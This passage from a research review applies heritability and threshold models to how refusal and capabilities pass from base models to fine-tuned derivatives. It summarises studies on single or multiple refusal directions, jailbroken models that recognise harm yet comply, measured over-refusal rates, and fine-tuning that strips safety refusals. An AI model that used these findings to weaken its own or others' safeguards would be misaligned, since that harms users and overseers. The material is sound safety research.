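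Geneticists sometimes use two thresholds on one scale to separate no disease, mild disease and severe disease. Partial refusal might fit between compliance and full refusal in the same way. Asking for clarification is harder to place, because it may reflect uncertainty about the request more than a moderate tendency to refuse.

### One internal direction or several

The threshold model also assumes that liability has only one dimension, and researchers have looked for something similar inside language models. A model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, and a direction is a pattern of increases and decreases in them. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction controls much of refusal. Pushing a model's activity in this direction makes it refuse even harmless requests.

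*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later identified sets of directions that affect refusal, spanning up to five dimensions in every model tested. Zhao and colleagues (2025, summarized in *Minionese*) found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A jailbroken model may therefore still represent a request as harmful while complying with it.

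Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, partly reconcile these findings. They estimated directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. But pushing a model along almost any of them had nearly the same effect, raising refusal of harmful and harmless prompts together. Their effects differed mainly in the wording of the refusals, with some directions producing moral objections and others producing reminders that the model isn't human.

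This supports treating the decision to refuse as roughly one-dimensional. Some of the similarity may be a ceiling effect, though, because at the strengths used in the main comparison, most of the directions made the models refuse more than 90% of all prompts. Joad and colleagues found the same general trade-off with weaker pushes, but other tests suggested that declining incomplete or impossible requests relies partly on separate components. All three of their models were also fairly small, at 7 to 9 billion parameters.

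The separation of harmfulness from refusal may matter more for heritability than the number of directions. A derivative could lose either its parent's ability to recognize harm or its tendency to refuse when it does, while inheriting the other. Either loss would lower the refusal rate, and a single liability would not distinguish them.

### Over-refusal and the shared threshold

Over-refusal helps to distinguish these two changes, because a model that refuses too readily will also turn away harmless requests. Psychologists use signal detection theory for similar problems, such as how well witnesses recognize a face. Applied to refusal, it gives harmful and harmless prompts separate bell curves of liability with one threshold for both. If H is the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses and F is the share of harmless ones, then

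d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the two curves, so it measures how well the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A lower c means the model is more likely to refuse any request, harmful or harmless.

Gupta and Tanwisuth measured both in 13 models under system prompts that differed in their instructions and clarity. When they set aside the variation due to other factors, the choice of model accounted for 91% of the variation in d′ and 94% in c, while the type of instruction accounted for 8% in d′ and 29% in c. Clearer instructions lowered c without reliably changing d′. Based on their averages, going from the vaguest to the most detailed prompts would raise refusal of harmful requests from about 75% to 80%, and of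 harmless requests from about 4.6% to 5.8%.

This suggests that d′ would be the steadier trait to follow through a lineage when testers can't control the system prompt. The evidence is limited, though, because the three most advanced models each answered only 28 to 30 different requests, and a human rater agreed with just 69% of the automatic labels in a sample of those models' responses. The high shares for the choice of model also include the effects of each model's own post-training, so they are not heritabilities.

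If models differed only in their refusal threshold, those that over-refused most would comply least with harmful requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance across its 21 models (r = −0.03). Harmful compliance was near zero in several models, and this floor effect may have weakened the correlation, but individual models also show real differences in d′. The last two columns below, calculated from the study's rates, are approximate because the study counts a harmless answer to a harmful prompt as safe, even if the model didn't refuse.

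| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 4.0 | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 5.4 | −0.3 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 1.4 | −0.5 |

The Llama and DeepSeek models differ mainly in their thresholds. Qwen and Airavata have similar thresholds, but Qwen is far better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

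Fine-tuning can change over-refusal while barely affecting the refusal rate for harmful requests. Kim and Kim trained copies of the same base models on the same 256 harmful requests but varied the wording of the model answers. The usual answers began with a stock apology and then gave a reason for refusing. The alternative answers omitted the apology and gave a reason specific to the request. For Llama-3.1-8B, this change raised compliance with harmless questions that sound dangerous from 39% to 80%, while compliance with one set of harmful requests rose only from 2% to 4%. These figures imply that d′ increased from about 1.8 to 2.6. A survey that tested only plainly harmful requests would have measured refusal rates of 98% and 96% and probably recorded the two derivatives as nearly identical.

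## What a heritability figure does not say

Even a precise heritability, estimated on the right scale from a well-designed experiment, measures less than its name suggests. The classic warning is *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin 2006, first published in 1974), which argues against the idea that a highly heritable trait, such as IQ, must be hard to change by improving people's circumstances. If that were true, he points out, nobody could treat inherited metabolic diseases. A trait can have a heritability of 1 and still change completely in a new environment.

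### Lewontin's argument

If a derivative model refuses 60% of harmful prompts, nobody can credit 40 of those points to the base model and 20 to the recipe. According to Lewontin, a plant's height can't be divided this way either, because genes and environment contribute to it like two men building a wall, one mixing the mortar and the other laying the bricks. If both men laid bricks, we could compare their contributions by counting each man's bricks, but it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

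Geneticists therefore ask how much of the plants' deviation from average height is associated with differences in their genes. Lewontin complains that people treat the answer as if it settled the original question. The answer depends on how much each cause varies in the population. If the environment seems to matter little, the trait may be insensitive to it, or the whole population may live in similar conditions. Chang and colleagues gave every model the same safety training, so the base models' large share of the variance in their experiment is no evidence that refusal would persist under different safety training.

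Lewontin made the case again in a 1975 article with the population geneticist Marcus Feldman. *Diversity and its causes* (Shen and Feldman, 2022) places Lewontin's papers on heritability within a longer campaign against biological determinism. Geneticists accept part of the argument, since their formal definition limits heritability to one population. Visscher (2008) also limits it to a particular measurement at a particular time or age.

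### When the best base model depends on the recipe

Lewontin preferred to study the norm of reaction, a curve that shows how one genotype's trait changes across a range of environments. Macmillan's *The norm of reaction concept*, a textbook figure, shows how cuttings from seven plants grew at three elevations. One plant was the tallest at sea level and at the highest site but among the shortest at the middle site. Lewontin plotted similar curves for the survival of fruit fly larvae at three temperatures. A few genotypes did badly throughout, but many of the other curves crossed.

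For a base model, the environments can be recipes, and the curve then shows how its derivatives score under each one. Suppose that derivatives of base model A score 80 under recipe 1 and 20 under recipe 2, while derivatives of base model B score 60 under both. Neither base model is better in general, because the choice depends on the recipe. Yet a survey with equal numbers of derivatives from each would produce a single figure for the base model's share of the variance. Leaving chance aside, that figure would depend on how many developers used each recipe:

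| Derivatives made with recipe 1 | A's average | B's average | Base model's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 60 | 100% |
| Half | 50 | 60 | 5% |
| Two thirds | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| 90% | 74 | 60 | 23% |
| All | 80 | 60 | 100% |

Each recipe has the same effect on a given model in every row. Only the popularity of the recipes differs, and this alone moves the share from 0% to 100% and changes which base model looks better.

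When the recipes are equally common, the total variance is 475, of which the base models account for 25 (5%), the recipes for 225 and the interaction for 225. The variance would disappear if every developer switched to B, whose derivatives always score 60, and nearly double to 900 if they all switched to A. The base models' 5% share therefore doesn't predict how the variance would change if every developer used the same base model. Lewontin uses this kind of result to argue that an analysis of variance doesn't really separate causes, since removing one source of variation can increase the total.

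*On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective* (Lu and Bourrat, 2022) works through a milder case with two plant genotypes at three temperatures. In the first version, one genotype grows to heights of 5, 10 and 15 units and the other to 15, 20 and 25. Heritability is 0.6, and giving every plant the same genotype reduces the variance by 60%, whichever genotype it is. In the second version, the second genotype's heights are 27, 20 and 13. Heritability is now 0.503, but the variance falls by 66% if all the plants have the first genotype and by 34% if they all have the second. The heritability is the average of these two reductions. The 5% in the example with two base models is likewise the average of a fall of 100% and a rise of 89%.

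Lewontin allows an exception when the curves are parallel, because the gap between any two genotypes is then the same in every environment. A survey that finds little interaction does not show that the curves are parallel, since it may have covered only a narrow range of environments. If every surveyed recipe resembled recipe 1, for instance, A's advantage would look dependable. The interactions that Harada and colleagues found make parallel curves a risky assumption for language models.

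### Seeds in two soils

*Philosophy of Science that Ignores Science* (Sesardic, 2000) describes Lewontin's best-known example, from 1970. A grower takes two handfuls of seed from the same genetically mixed batch and plants one in rich soil and the other in poor soil. All the differences in height within each plot are genetic, but the difference between the plots is entirely due to the soil.

A developer could randomly divide forty base models into two groups and train one group with a cautious recipe and the other with a permissive one. Differences among the base models might then account for all the variance in refusal within each group but essentially none of the gap between the groups' averages.

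Sesardic accepts the logic of the example but argues that critics of heritability take too much from it. High heritability within groups still limits the possible explanations for a gap between them, because the higher it is, the more the groups' recipes would have to differ to explain the whole gap. Suppose that two groups of derivatives differ by 10 points on average and that scores within each group have a standard deviation of 10. If base models account for 80% of the variance within groups, recipes account for at most 20%, a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. Ordinary differences in recipe could then explain the whole gap only if the two groups' typical recipes were at least 2.24 of these standard deviations apart. If base models accounted for 40%, the standard deviation for recipes would be at most about 7.7 points, and a distance of 1.29 would be enough.

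The limit doesn't apply to a factor that is the same within each group but differs between groups, like the soil in Lewontin's example. Sesardic argues that such factors are hard to find in human populations, but they are probably common among AI models. A company may use the same in-house recipe for every model it releases. High heritability among each company's own models would then be weak evidence about why two companies' models differ.

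### Variance share and faithful transmission

A trait can be heritable in the everyday sense, meaning that parents reliably pass it on, without having a high heritability. Suppose that every base model in a population refuses to explain how to make nerve gas and that every derivative refuses too. Transmission is perfect, but there is no variance to divide, so heritability is 0/0, which is undefined. If chance made a few derivatives' scores differ slightly, heritability would be 0. *Heritability and Genetic Causation* (Oftedal, 2005) makes the same point about organisms, noting that a heritability near zero may mean only that the whole population has the same relevant genes.

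A heritability figure can be low because the base models are similar to one another. If the variance among derivatives is 16 between base models and 4 within them, the base model's share is 16/20, or 0.8. If a more uniform set of base models, with a variance of only 1 between them, receives the same recipe and the variance within them stays at 4, the share falls to 1/5, or 0.2, although each derivative still inherits its base model's full deviation from the average.

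The regression slope would be 1 in both populations if testers measured the base models precisely, but it would be harder to estimate in the second. With twenty base models and one derivative each, its standard error would be about 0.11 in the first population and 0.45 in the second. If developers' base models became more alike over the years, refusal could therefore seem to become less heritable even if fine-tuning preserved it as well as before.

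Part of the confusion arises because the word "heritability" has several meanings. Jacquard's "Heritability: One Word, Three Concepts" (1983) distinguishes the broad-sense share of variance, the narrow-sense share, and the slope of the regression of offspring on parents, whatever its cause. Bourrat's *Unifying heritability in evolutionary theory* (2022) gives an example in which the slope and the shares differ. Genetically identical plants grow in rich and poor patches, and their offspring grow in the same kind of patch as their parents. Tall plants have tall offspring, so the slope is positive, but both shares are zero because there is no genetic variance.

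The same could happen if several companies used identical copies of one base model, each with its own system prompt, and each company tested its copy and the derivatives under that prompt. Copies that seemed cautious would then have derivatives that seemed cautious too. A developer who chose one of these copies for its caution would gain nothing after replacing the prompt.

To avoid such conflicts, Bourrat defines heritability as a product:

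h² = β × Var(I)/Var(P)

I stands for the intrinsic part of a trait, the part that doesn't come from differences in surroundings, and P for the trait as measured. The coefficient β is the slope of offspring on parents for the intrinsic part alone, so it measures how faithfully parents pass that part on. The ratio is the intrinsic share of the variance among parents. The earlier formula for the slope in a model lineage, b = k × V_G/V_P, has the same form, with k in place of β.

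Keeping k and the variance share separate is useful because different combinations can produce the same heritability. Two surveys might both find a heritability of 0.4, one with a k of 0.5 and a variance share of 0.8, the other with a k of 1 and a share of 0.4. In the first survey, the recipe erases half of every difference between base models, while in the second it preserves the differences in full but the test is noisy. A longer test could raise the second survey's heritability to nearly 1, but the first's to no more than 0.5.

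Selection doesn't require faithful copying. Godfrey-Smith (2007) argues in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that offspring need only resemble their own parents more than they resemble other members of the parents' generation. If a derivative agrees with its base model on 99% of prompts but agrees equally often with every other base model, there are no inherited differences for selection to act on. Agreement of 60% could be enough if the derivative agreed with other base models on 50% of prompts.

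Godfrey-Smith uses the slope because it doesn't presuppose genes, but he calls heritability "quite a blunt instrument", partly because a consistent bias in transmission can cancel the effect of selection. Bourrat argues in *How to Read ‘Heritability’ in the Recipe Approach to Natural Selection* that the concept should cover persistence as well as resemblance. Persistence seems especially relevant to AI because a base model usually stays available after its derivatives appear, so the average trait of the models in use depends on both generations.

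### The case for a causal reading

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of biology agree that heritability analyses are misleading about the genetic causes of human traits, but several have defended a causal interpretation. Oftedal examines Sesardic's 1993 argument that a heritability estimate can identify causes within one population even if it doesn't apply elsewhere, and that it should hold approximately in similar conditions. Sesardic also argued that parallel norms of reaction are more common than Lewontin thought.

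Oftedal accepts the first of these claims and compares it to pressing a key to move a cursor, where the key press causes the movement even though it would do nothing without the right hardware and software. In the same way, a developer can treat the choice of base model as a cause of the derivative's refusal rate if the recipe is fixed, but can't rely on the same heritability figure if the recipe is also changing. Oftedal is more skeptical of Sesardic's other claims, because it is hard to tell whether two human environments are similar and there is little evidence about norms of reaction for human behavior.

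AI developers can avoid much of this dispute by running a crossed experiment, which measures the norms of reaction directly and which nobody could run on people. When the curves are parallel and the recipes are assigned independently, Lu and Bourrat's result gives heritability a clear causal meaning, as the share of the variance that would disappear if all the derivatives came from the same base model. When the curves cross, the experimenter has to specify which base model.

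Heritability is harder to interpret when genotypes and environments are correlated. In one of Lewontin's examples, genes affect skin color, employers discriminate by skin color, and the victims earn less. An analysis of variance would classify the resulting differences in economic success as heritable. In *Interpreting Heritability Causally* (2017), Lynch and Bourrat propose counting such variance as heritable because genetic differences started the causal chain.

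Under their proposal, if a base model's reputation for caution attracted developers who then added more safety training, the additional caution would count as heritable even though the base model's weights did not contain it. A heritability figure that included this caution might help predict what public derivatives will be like, but it would mislead a company that planned to use its own training recipe.

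A causal reading of a large variance share for "base model" also leaves open whether the cause is the pretraining data, the model's size or earlier safety training. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticizes Lewontin's own examples for blurring this line between statistical effects and measurable factors. Changing the data, size and safety training separately would help to identify the cause.

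Lewontin conceded that an analysis of variance can help predict how fast selection will change a population, as long as it separates additive from other genetic variance. Bourrat cites the success of breeding programs as evidence that local estimates can be useful.

### Which measure answers which question

Suppose that in the crossed example A refused 70% of harmful prompts before fine-tuning and B refused 60%. Under recipe 2, their derivatives refuse 20% and 60%, respectively. The base model accounts for all the variance among these derivatives, but A's 10-point lead has become a 40-point deficit. The regression slope of −4 reflects the reversal, but a slope from only two base models is unreliable. The mean refusal rate falls by 25 points, which matches neither lineage, because A lost 50 points and B lost none.

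| Question | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the variation among these derivatives goes with their base models? | Variance share | It changes with the mix of base models and recipes |
| If one base model scores ten points above another, how large a gap should we expect between their derivatives? | Slope | It can be high even if every model loses most of the trait |
| Does a recipe raise or lower the trait overall? | Change in the mean | Gains in some lineages can hide losses in others |
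| Has a particular derivative kept its base model's behavior? | Retention within the lineage | Chance and ceilings can make retention look better or worse than it is |

A company that has already chosen its base model and wants to know whether fine-tuning has damaged its safeguards needs the last of these measures. Comparing total scores may not be enough. B and its derivative each refuse 60 of 100 prompts, but perhaps only 40 of those prompts are the same, which would mean the derivative has kept two thirds of B's refusals. Two unrelated models that each refused 60 prompts at random would have about 36 in common, so an overlap of 40 is only slightly more than chance would produce.

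## How well base models' benchmark scores predict their derivatives' scores

The studies closest to a parent–offspring regression for AI models measure capabilities. Most report how well base models' scores rank their derivatives, and few let readers calculate a regression slope. The accuracy of these rankings ranges from worse than chance to nearly perfect, depending largely on which base models the researchers compared.

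### Base models of equal size

In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) made 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model. They continued its pretraining on about 100 billion tokens of text, each time changing the training objective, the mix of sources, or how they filtered and labeled the text. They then fine-tuned all the variants in the same way on three kinds of task. Across the 1,225 pairs of variants, they counted how often a measurement taken before fine-tuning correctly predicted which of the two did better afterward.

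Perplexity, the usual measure of progress in pretraining, identified the better model in only 33% to 38% of pairs, which is worse than chance. A likely reason is that some variants were trained partly to fill in missing stretches of text, not just to predict the next token. Earlier research had found that gap-filling helps with later fine-tuning, but ordinary perplexity puts these variants at a disadvantage because it measures next-token prediction. When Zeng and colleagues calculated perplexity on gap-filling instead, it identified the better model in 61% to 70% of pairs.

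The best single predictor was a few-shot score, which measures how well a base model answers questions after seeing a few worked examples in the prompt. A parent–offspring regression would normally use the same task in both generations, but that worked well for only one of the three tasks. For the other two, the few-shot score on questions with retrieved documents was a better guide than the few-shot score on the task itself:

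| Task after fine-tuning | Pairs ranked correctly by few-shot score on the same task | Pairs ranked correctly by few-shot score on questions with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | 57% | 70% |
| Questions with retrieved documents | 77% | 77% |
| Questions answered from memory | 47% | 70% |

An analyst who tested only memory questions would have concluded that derivatives don't inherit this ability at all. Yang and Park's results with networks trained on city positions also show that choosing the wrong parental trait can mislead.

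Combining five measurements with a machine-learning classifier raised the accuracy to 73–75%. The errors were mostly on pairs with similar fine-tuned scores. The classifier did little better than chance on the fifth of pairs with the closest scores, but was right about 90% of the time on the fifth with the largest differences.

Fine-tuning can also change the ranking of checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different stages of pretraining. In *No Second Run*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model from scratch and fine-tuned 23 of its checkpoints. They used the same recipe within each of two groups, with two passes through the fine-tuning data for the 13 earlier checkpoints and one pass for the 10 later ones. The Spearman correlation between scores before and after fine-tuning, which compares ranks instead of the scores themselves, was 0.80 for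 the earlier group and 0.44 for the later group. In the earlier group, the checkpoint that ranked sixth before fine-tuning ranked first after it, and the original leader dropped to third.

The two checkpoints ended only 0.6 points apart, and the researchers didn't repeat the fine-tuning with other random seeds, so chance could explain the swap. Chance is less likely to explain the longer trend over the last six checkpoints in the group, where base scores stayed near 61 while fine-tuned scores climbed from 65.3 to 66.8. Someone watching only the base scores might have stopped training too early.

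### What train-before-test measures

A model may do well on a benchmark because it is capable or because its developer trained it on similar material. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) reduced the effect of such prior training by fine-tuning every model on a benchmark's own training examples before testing it. They applied this method, which they call train-before-test, to 61 models with fewer than 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models.

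The researchers used Kendall's τ to measure how closely benchmarks agree on the ranking of models. It is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.51 for the models as released and 0.74 after the same fine-tuning. Leaving ties aside, this means two benchmarks agreed on about three quarters of pairs before fine-tuning and 87% after it. For MRPC, a benchmark that tests whether models can tell if two sentences mean the same thing, the average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.73.

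The size of this change can be estimated by assuming that each score is the sum of a model's general potential and something specific to the benchmark, both normally distributed. A τ of 0.51 then corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.72, and a τ of 0.74 to about 0.92. The benchmark-specific part would account for 28% of the variance before fine-tuning and 8% after. That part includes special preparation, but also real specialization and chance. In the study's analysis, the share of variance that a single underlying factor could explain rose from 69% to 85%, and this factor closely followed pretraining compute.

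So these models' potential, meaning how well they perform after equal preparation, seems largely general. A model that responds well to fine-tuning for one benchmark usually responds well to fine-tuning for others.

The rise in τ is not an estimate of heritability, because τ compares one set of fine-tuned models with another and doesn't use the scores of the models they came from. If fine-tuning had shrunk every gap between models to a tenth of its size, τ would be just as high. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned each model with fixed settings and didn't use repeated runs to estimate the variance due to chance. The 61 models include instruction-tuned versions alongside base models from the same families, so they aren't 61 independent parents.

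Another result in the same study is closer to a parent–offspring comparison. Zhang and colleagues ranked the models by perplexity before fine-tuning and by benchmark score after it. For models that had only been pretrained, the average τ between the two rankings was 0.77, so ranking by perplexity put nearly nine in ten pairs in the right order. For instruction-tuned models it was 0.50, perhaps because their earlier fine-tuning had changed their perplexity without a corresponding change in how well they could score after further fine-tuning.

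### Why the range of base models changes the answer

Ranking base models by perplexity therefore worked very well for one collection and worse than chance for another. This is partly because Zhang and colleagues compared models of many sizes, whereas Zeng and colleagues held size constant. Heritability figures all depend on the population measured in this way.

Suppose that fine-tuning fully preserves the score gaps between base models, so the slope is 1, that other influences scatter the derivatives' scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that all scores are normally distributed.

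| Standard deviation of base scores | Slope | Correlation | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points (many sizes) | 1 | 0.96 | 91% |
| 1 point (one size) | 1 | 0.32 | 60% |

In the second row, the base models' advantages are too small to distinguish from the scatter. The checkpoints in *No Second Run* show the same effect. Base scores across the group of thirteen span 2.7 points, and the rank correlation is 0.80. The last six span less than 0.7 points, and the correlation across those six alone is about −0.55. With only six checkpoints and no repeated seeds, the negative sign means little, but the strong positive relationship is clearly absent.

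A narrow range can't fully explain the results for perplexity, because it would pull accuracy toward 50%, not below it. When models differ in size, more compute tends to improve both perplexity and scores after fine-tuning. The 50 variants differed instead in training objectives and data, and some of these choices apparently improved one while worsening the other. If so, the slope relating them has opposite signs in the two groups, and a developer who estimated it from models of different sizes would be misled when choosing between two models of the same size.

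A slope can also depend heavily on one unusual parent. *No Second Run* fine-tuned six base models from several developers in the same way, each with 26 to 35 billion parameters. The models ranked in the same order on 13 base benchmarks beforehand and 13 general benchmarks afterward. A regression on the published averages has a slope of 0.93. Without Gemma 4, which started ten points below the next-lowest model, the slope is 0.49, although the correlation remains above 0.9. Neither slope measures how much of each gap between models survived fine-tuning, because the benchmarks before and after were different.

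Base models' scores also didn't predict every skill well. On five further tests of long documents, factual recall and learning from context, the study's own model averaged 28.7 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning averaged 10.5, although both had started at about 73 points.

### Comparisons of public releases

Other studies pair a base model with the finished version its developer released. This takes much less compute than fine-tuning every model, but each developer uses its own fine-tuning recipe, so better base models may also have had better recipes.

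Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, looked for early signs of skill as a coding agent, a model that works on a software project over many steps. They measured that skill by the released model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues to fix. Five of the six base models they tested on the same task solved nothing, so their scores vary too little to estimate a slope relating base models' scores to released models' scores.

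Easier coding tests varied widely in how well they predicted the outcome across ten pairs of base and released models. HumanEval, which asks for short, self-contained functions, had a rank correlation of −0.39 with the outcome. RepoBench, which asks for the next line of code in a larger project, reached 0.83. These figures are imprecise with only ten pairs, and an approximate 95% interval for HumanEval's correlation runs from −0.8 to 0.3. Yu and colleagues suggest that the weaker tests predicted poorly partly because base models' scores were bunched together. Scores on MBPP, another test of short programs, ran from 67 to 86, compared with 39 to 81 for the outcome. But RepoBench scores covered only ten points and still ranked the models well, so the content of a test must matter as well as the spread of its scores.

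The researchers then built a test from successful work by stronger agents. They replayed each agent's steps, found the first step after which the program passed its tests, and measured the probability each base model assigned to that step. The rank correlation between this measure and the outcome was 0.96 using solutions from one benchmark and 0.92 using solutions from another.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, tested how well base models judge answers. For each question, they showed the models two answers, one that met every item on a checklist and one that violated some, and recorded how often each model preferred the better answer. Across 16 base models, these scores had correlations above 0.90 with the performance of the developers' instruction-tuned versions on open-ended tasks. Scores on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice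 exam, only weakly predicted performance on medical questions. But the base models ranged from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and larger ones generally did better on the new test, so size probably accounts for much of the high correlation.

Each study also ran a small check, training three base models the same way. Yu and colleagues used fine-tuning, and their models scored 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2%, ranking in the same order as the developers' public releases, which scored 38.8%, 60.5% and 69.2%. The releases scored 7 to 10 points higher, but the gaps between models were similar. Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the kinds of answer that earn a high score. As their test had predicted, a newer model with 4 billion parameters overtook an older one with 7 billion. On that test, the older model had picked the better medical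 answer only 41% of the time, worse than guessing, so it may have had trouble with the format.

| Study | Base models compared | Recipe | Agreement between base measure and derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 50 variants of one size | Same for all | 33% to 77% of pairs, depending on the measure |
| *No Second Run* | 23 checkpoints of one model | Same within each group | Rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.44 |
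| *No Second Run* | 6 models of similar size | Same for all | Same order on general benchmarks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Models of many sizes | Same for each benchmark | τ of 0.77 for models fresh from pretraining |
| Yu and colleagues | 10 models from several developers | Each developer's own | Rank correlations of −0.39 to 0.96, depending on the test |
| Yu and colleagues | 3 of those models | Same for all | Same order |
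| Li and colleagues | 16 models of many sizes | Each developer's own | Correlations above 0.90 |
| Li and colleagues | 3 of those models | Same for all | Same order |

Differences in recipe don't explain the main pattern, since the studies that used a common recipe include both the weakest predictions and some of the strongest. But the two checks with three models are too small to show how much the developers' recipes affected the larger comparisons.

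### Final scores and gains

A base score can predict a derivative's final score very well and still reveal nothing about how much the model will improve. If b is the slope of the final score y on the base score x, the slope of the gain is

Cov(x, y − x) / Var(x) = b − 1

If reinforcement learning added exactly 20 points to every model, b would be 1 and the final scores would be perfectly predictable, but the slope for the gain would be 0. A developer comparing two base models usually cares about the final score. The gain matters more when a developer is deciding whether further training is worth its cost.

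In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model and applied reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to checkpoints from different stages. They scored each checkpoint by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher one after it.

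A model with 4 billion parameters scored higher on competition mathematics than the smaller model both before and after the training, but it didn't gain more. Pretraining the smaller model on an extra 10 billion tokens, many of them mathematical, produced larger gains. The relationship may look more consistent than it is, because some runs on very early checkpoints failed to improve with certain random seeds, and the researchers reported the runs that succeeded.

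Which base model seems the better parent can also depend on how long the fine-tuning lasts. In *No Second Run*, the researchers' own model scored 31 on a test of calling software tools after a little fine-tuning, compared with 40 for Qwen3. By the end of fine-tuning, the researchers' model led by 49 to 46.

Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, examined the gains on individual problems by comparing 18 derivatives of two 1.5-billion-parameter base models. Sixteen were public releases made with various recipes, and Duan trained the other two. Most of the 18 were trained with reinforcement learning. Duan tested each derivative 64 times per problem on competition mathematics, focusing on problems that its base model solved occasionally, but in no more than about 10% of attempts.

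Derivatives of the same base model tended to improve on the same problems. This shared pattern accounted for 28% of the variation in a single derivative's gains for one base model and 36% for the other. Another 5% to 7% was sampling noise, and the rest was specific to the derivative. Averaging several derivatives cancels much of the specific part, so an ideal predictor could reach a correlation of about 0.9 with the average gain. That correlation is partly due to calculating every gain from the same estimate of the base model's success rate. With separate estimates, it falls to 0.80 for one base model and 0.84 for the other.

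The pattern seems to depend more on the base model than on the problems. On 152 problems that both base models could sometimes solve, the two models' average gains had a correlation of only 0.25. Duan's shares of variance divide up variation among problems, and two base models are far too few to estimate variation among parents, so the shares are not heritabilities. But the shares do show that derivatives of one base model can resemble one another in fine detail even when different groups trained them with different recipes.

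Measurements available before training explained little of this pattern. They included the base model's success rate, the probability it gave to correct solutions, and a larger model's success rate. The best of them, alone or combined, explained 30% and 24% of the predictable variation in gains for the two base models, compared with 54% and 58% for final accuracy. An existing derivative predicted a new derivative's gains better in 17 of 18 cases. For one base model, the gains of a single derivative from another group had an average correlation of 0.52 with those of a new one, compared with 0.36 for the best measurement of the base model itself. For the other base model, the correlations were 0.34 and 0.17. These results favor the progeny test, in which breeders judge a parent by measuring its offspring.

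## How much refusal, values and calibration carry over

Studies of refusal, values and calibration rarely include enough base models to show how well a base model's behavior predicts that of its derivatives. Most report only how the average changed after fine-tuning, though a few show whether the base models kept their rank order. For refusal, the experiment by Chang and colleagues seems to be the only one that measures how much of the variance among derivatives comes from their base models and how much comes from other sources.

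### Family resemblance in refusal

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found that refusal varied less within model families than between them. For example, over-refusal rose from 6.6% to 8.6% between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The paper reports F, the mean square between families divided by the mean square within them, as 5.73 for over-refusal and 3.42 for harmful compliance. The p-values of 0.07 and 0.14 fit a comparison of two families with three models each. If that was the design, the intraclass correlation, or the share of variance that lies between families, is (F − 1)/(F − 1 + 3), which gives 0.61 for over-refusal and 0.45 for harmful compliance. But with only two families, the 95% interval for each runs from 0 to nearly 1, so the estimates are almost uninformative.

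Adding more families would narrow the interval but wouldn't show that the resemblance comes from descent. For example, Meta pretrained Llama 3 from scratch, so any resemblance to Llama 2 reflects Meta's development practices rather than descent.

One pair of models in the audit shares ancestry but has different developers. DeepSeek-R1-7B appears to be the model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math on the output of its much larger R1 model. Qwen2.5-Math descends from Qwen2.5, so the DeepSeek model is related to Qwen-2.5-7B. Yet the DeepSeek model complied with nearly a third of harmful prompts, while Qwen-2.5-7B complied with almost none. Qwen-2.5-7B's caution probably came from post-training that the DeepSeek model's ancestors never received.

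### Refusal after further fine-tuning

Researchers can measure how much refusal survives by fine-tuning a model that already has safety training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* trained a small Llama model and a Mistral model on each of two general instruction datasets that contained no safety-related questions, then gave each fine-tuned model 440 unsafe requests. Harmful answers increased substantially in all four combinations of model and dataset.

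The researchers also had the Llama model write its own answers to the questions in each dataset, and trained it on those instead. This reduced refusal much less. The loss of refusal therefore seems to depend mainly on how unfamiliar the training answers are, rather than on fine-tuning itself. The result shows a change in the mean, but two base models are too few to test a ranking.

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Mistral and Llama models on three tasks in turn. After ordinary fine-tuning with the tasks in one order, Mistral complied with 75.3% of harmful requests and Llama with 41.0%. Repeated runs differed by only a few points, so the choice of base model mattered. But the 34-point gap after fine-tuning doesn't show how much of any earlier gap remained.

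The training recipe mattered even more. Averaged over three task orders, ordinary training reduced Mistral's refusal rate from 72% to 15%, while a recipe with replay, which mixes earlier examples back into training, raised it to 99%. A developer could hardly have predicted a derivative's refusal rate just from knowing that it came from Mistral.

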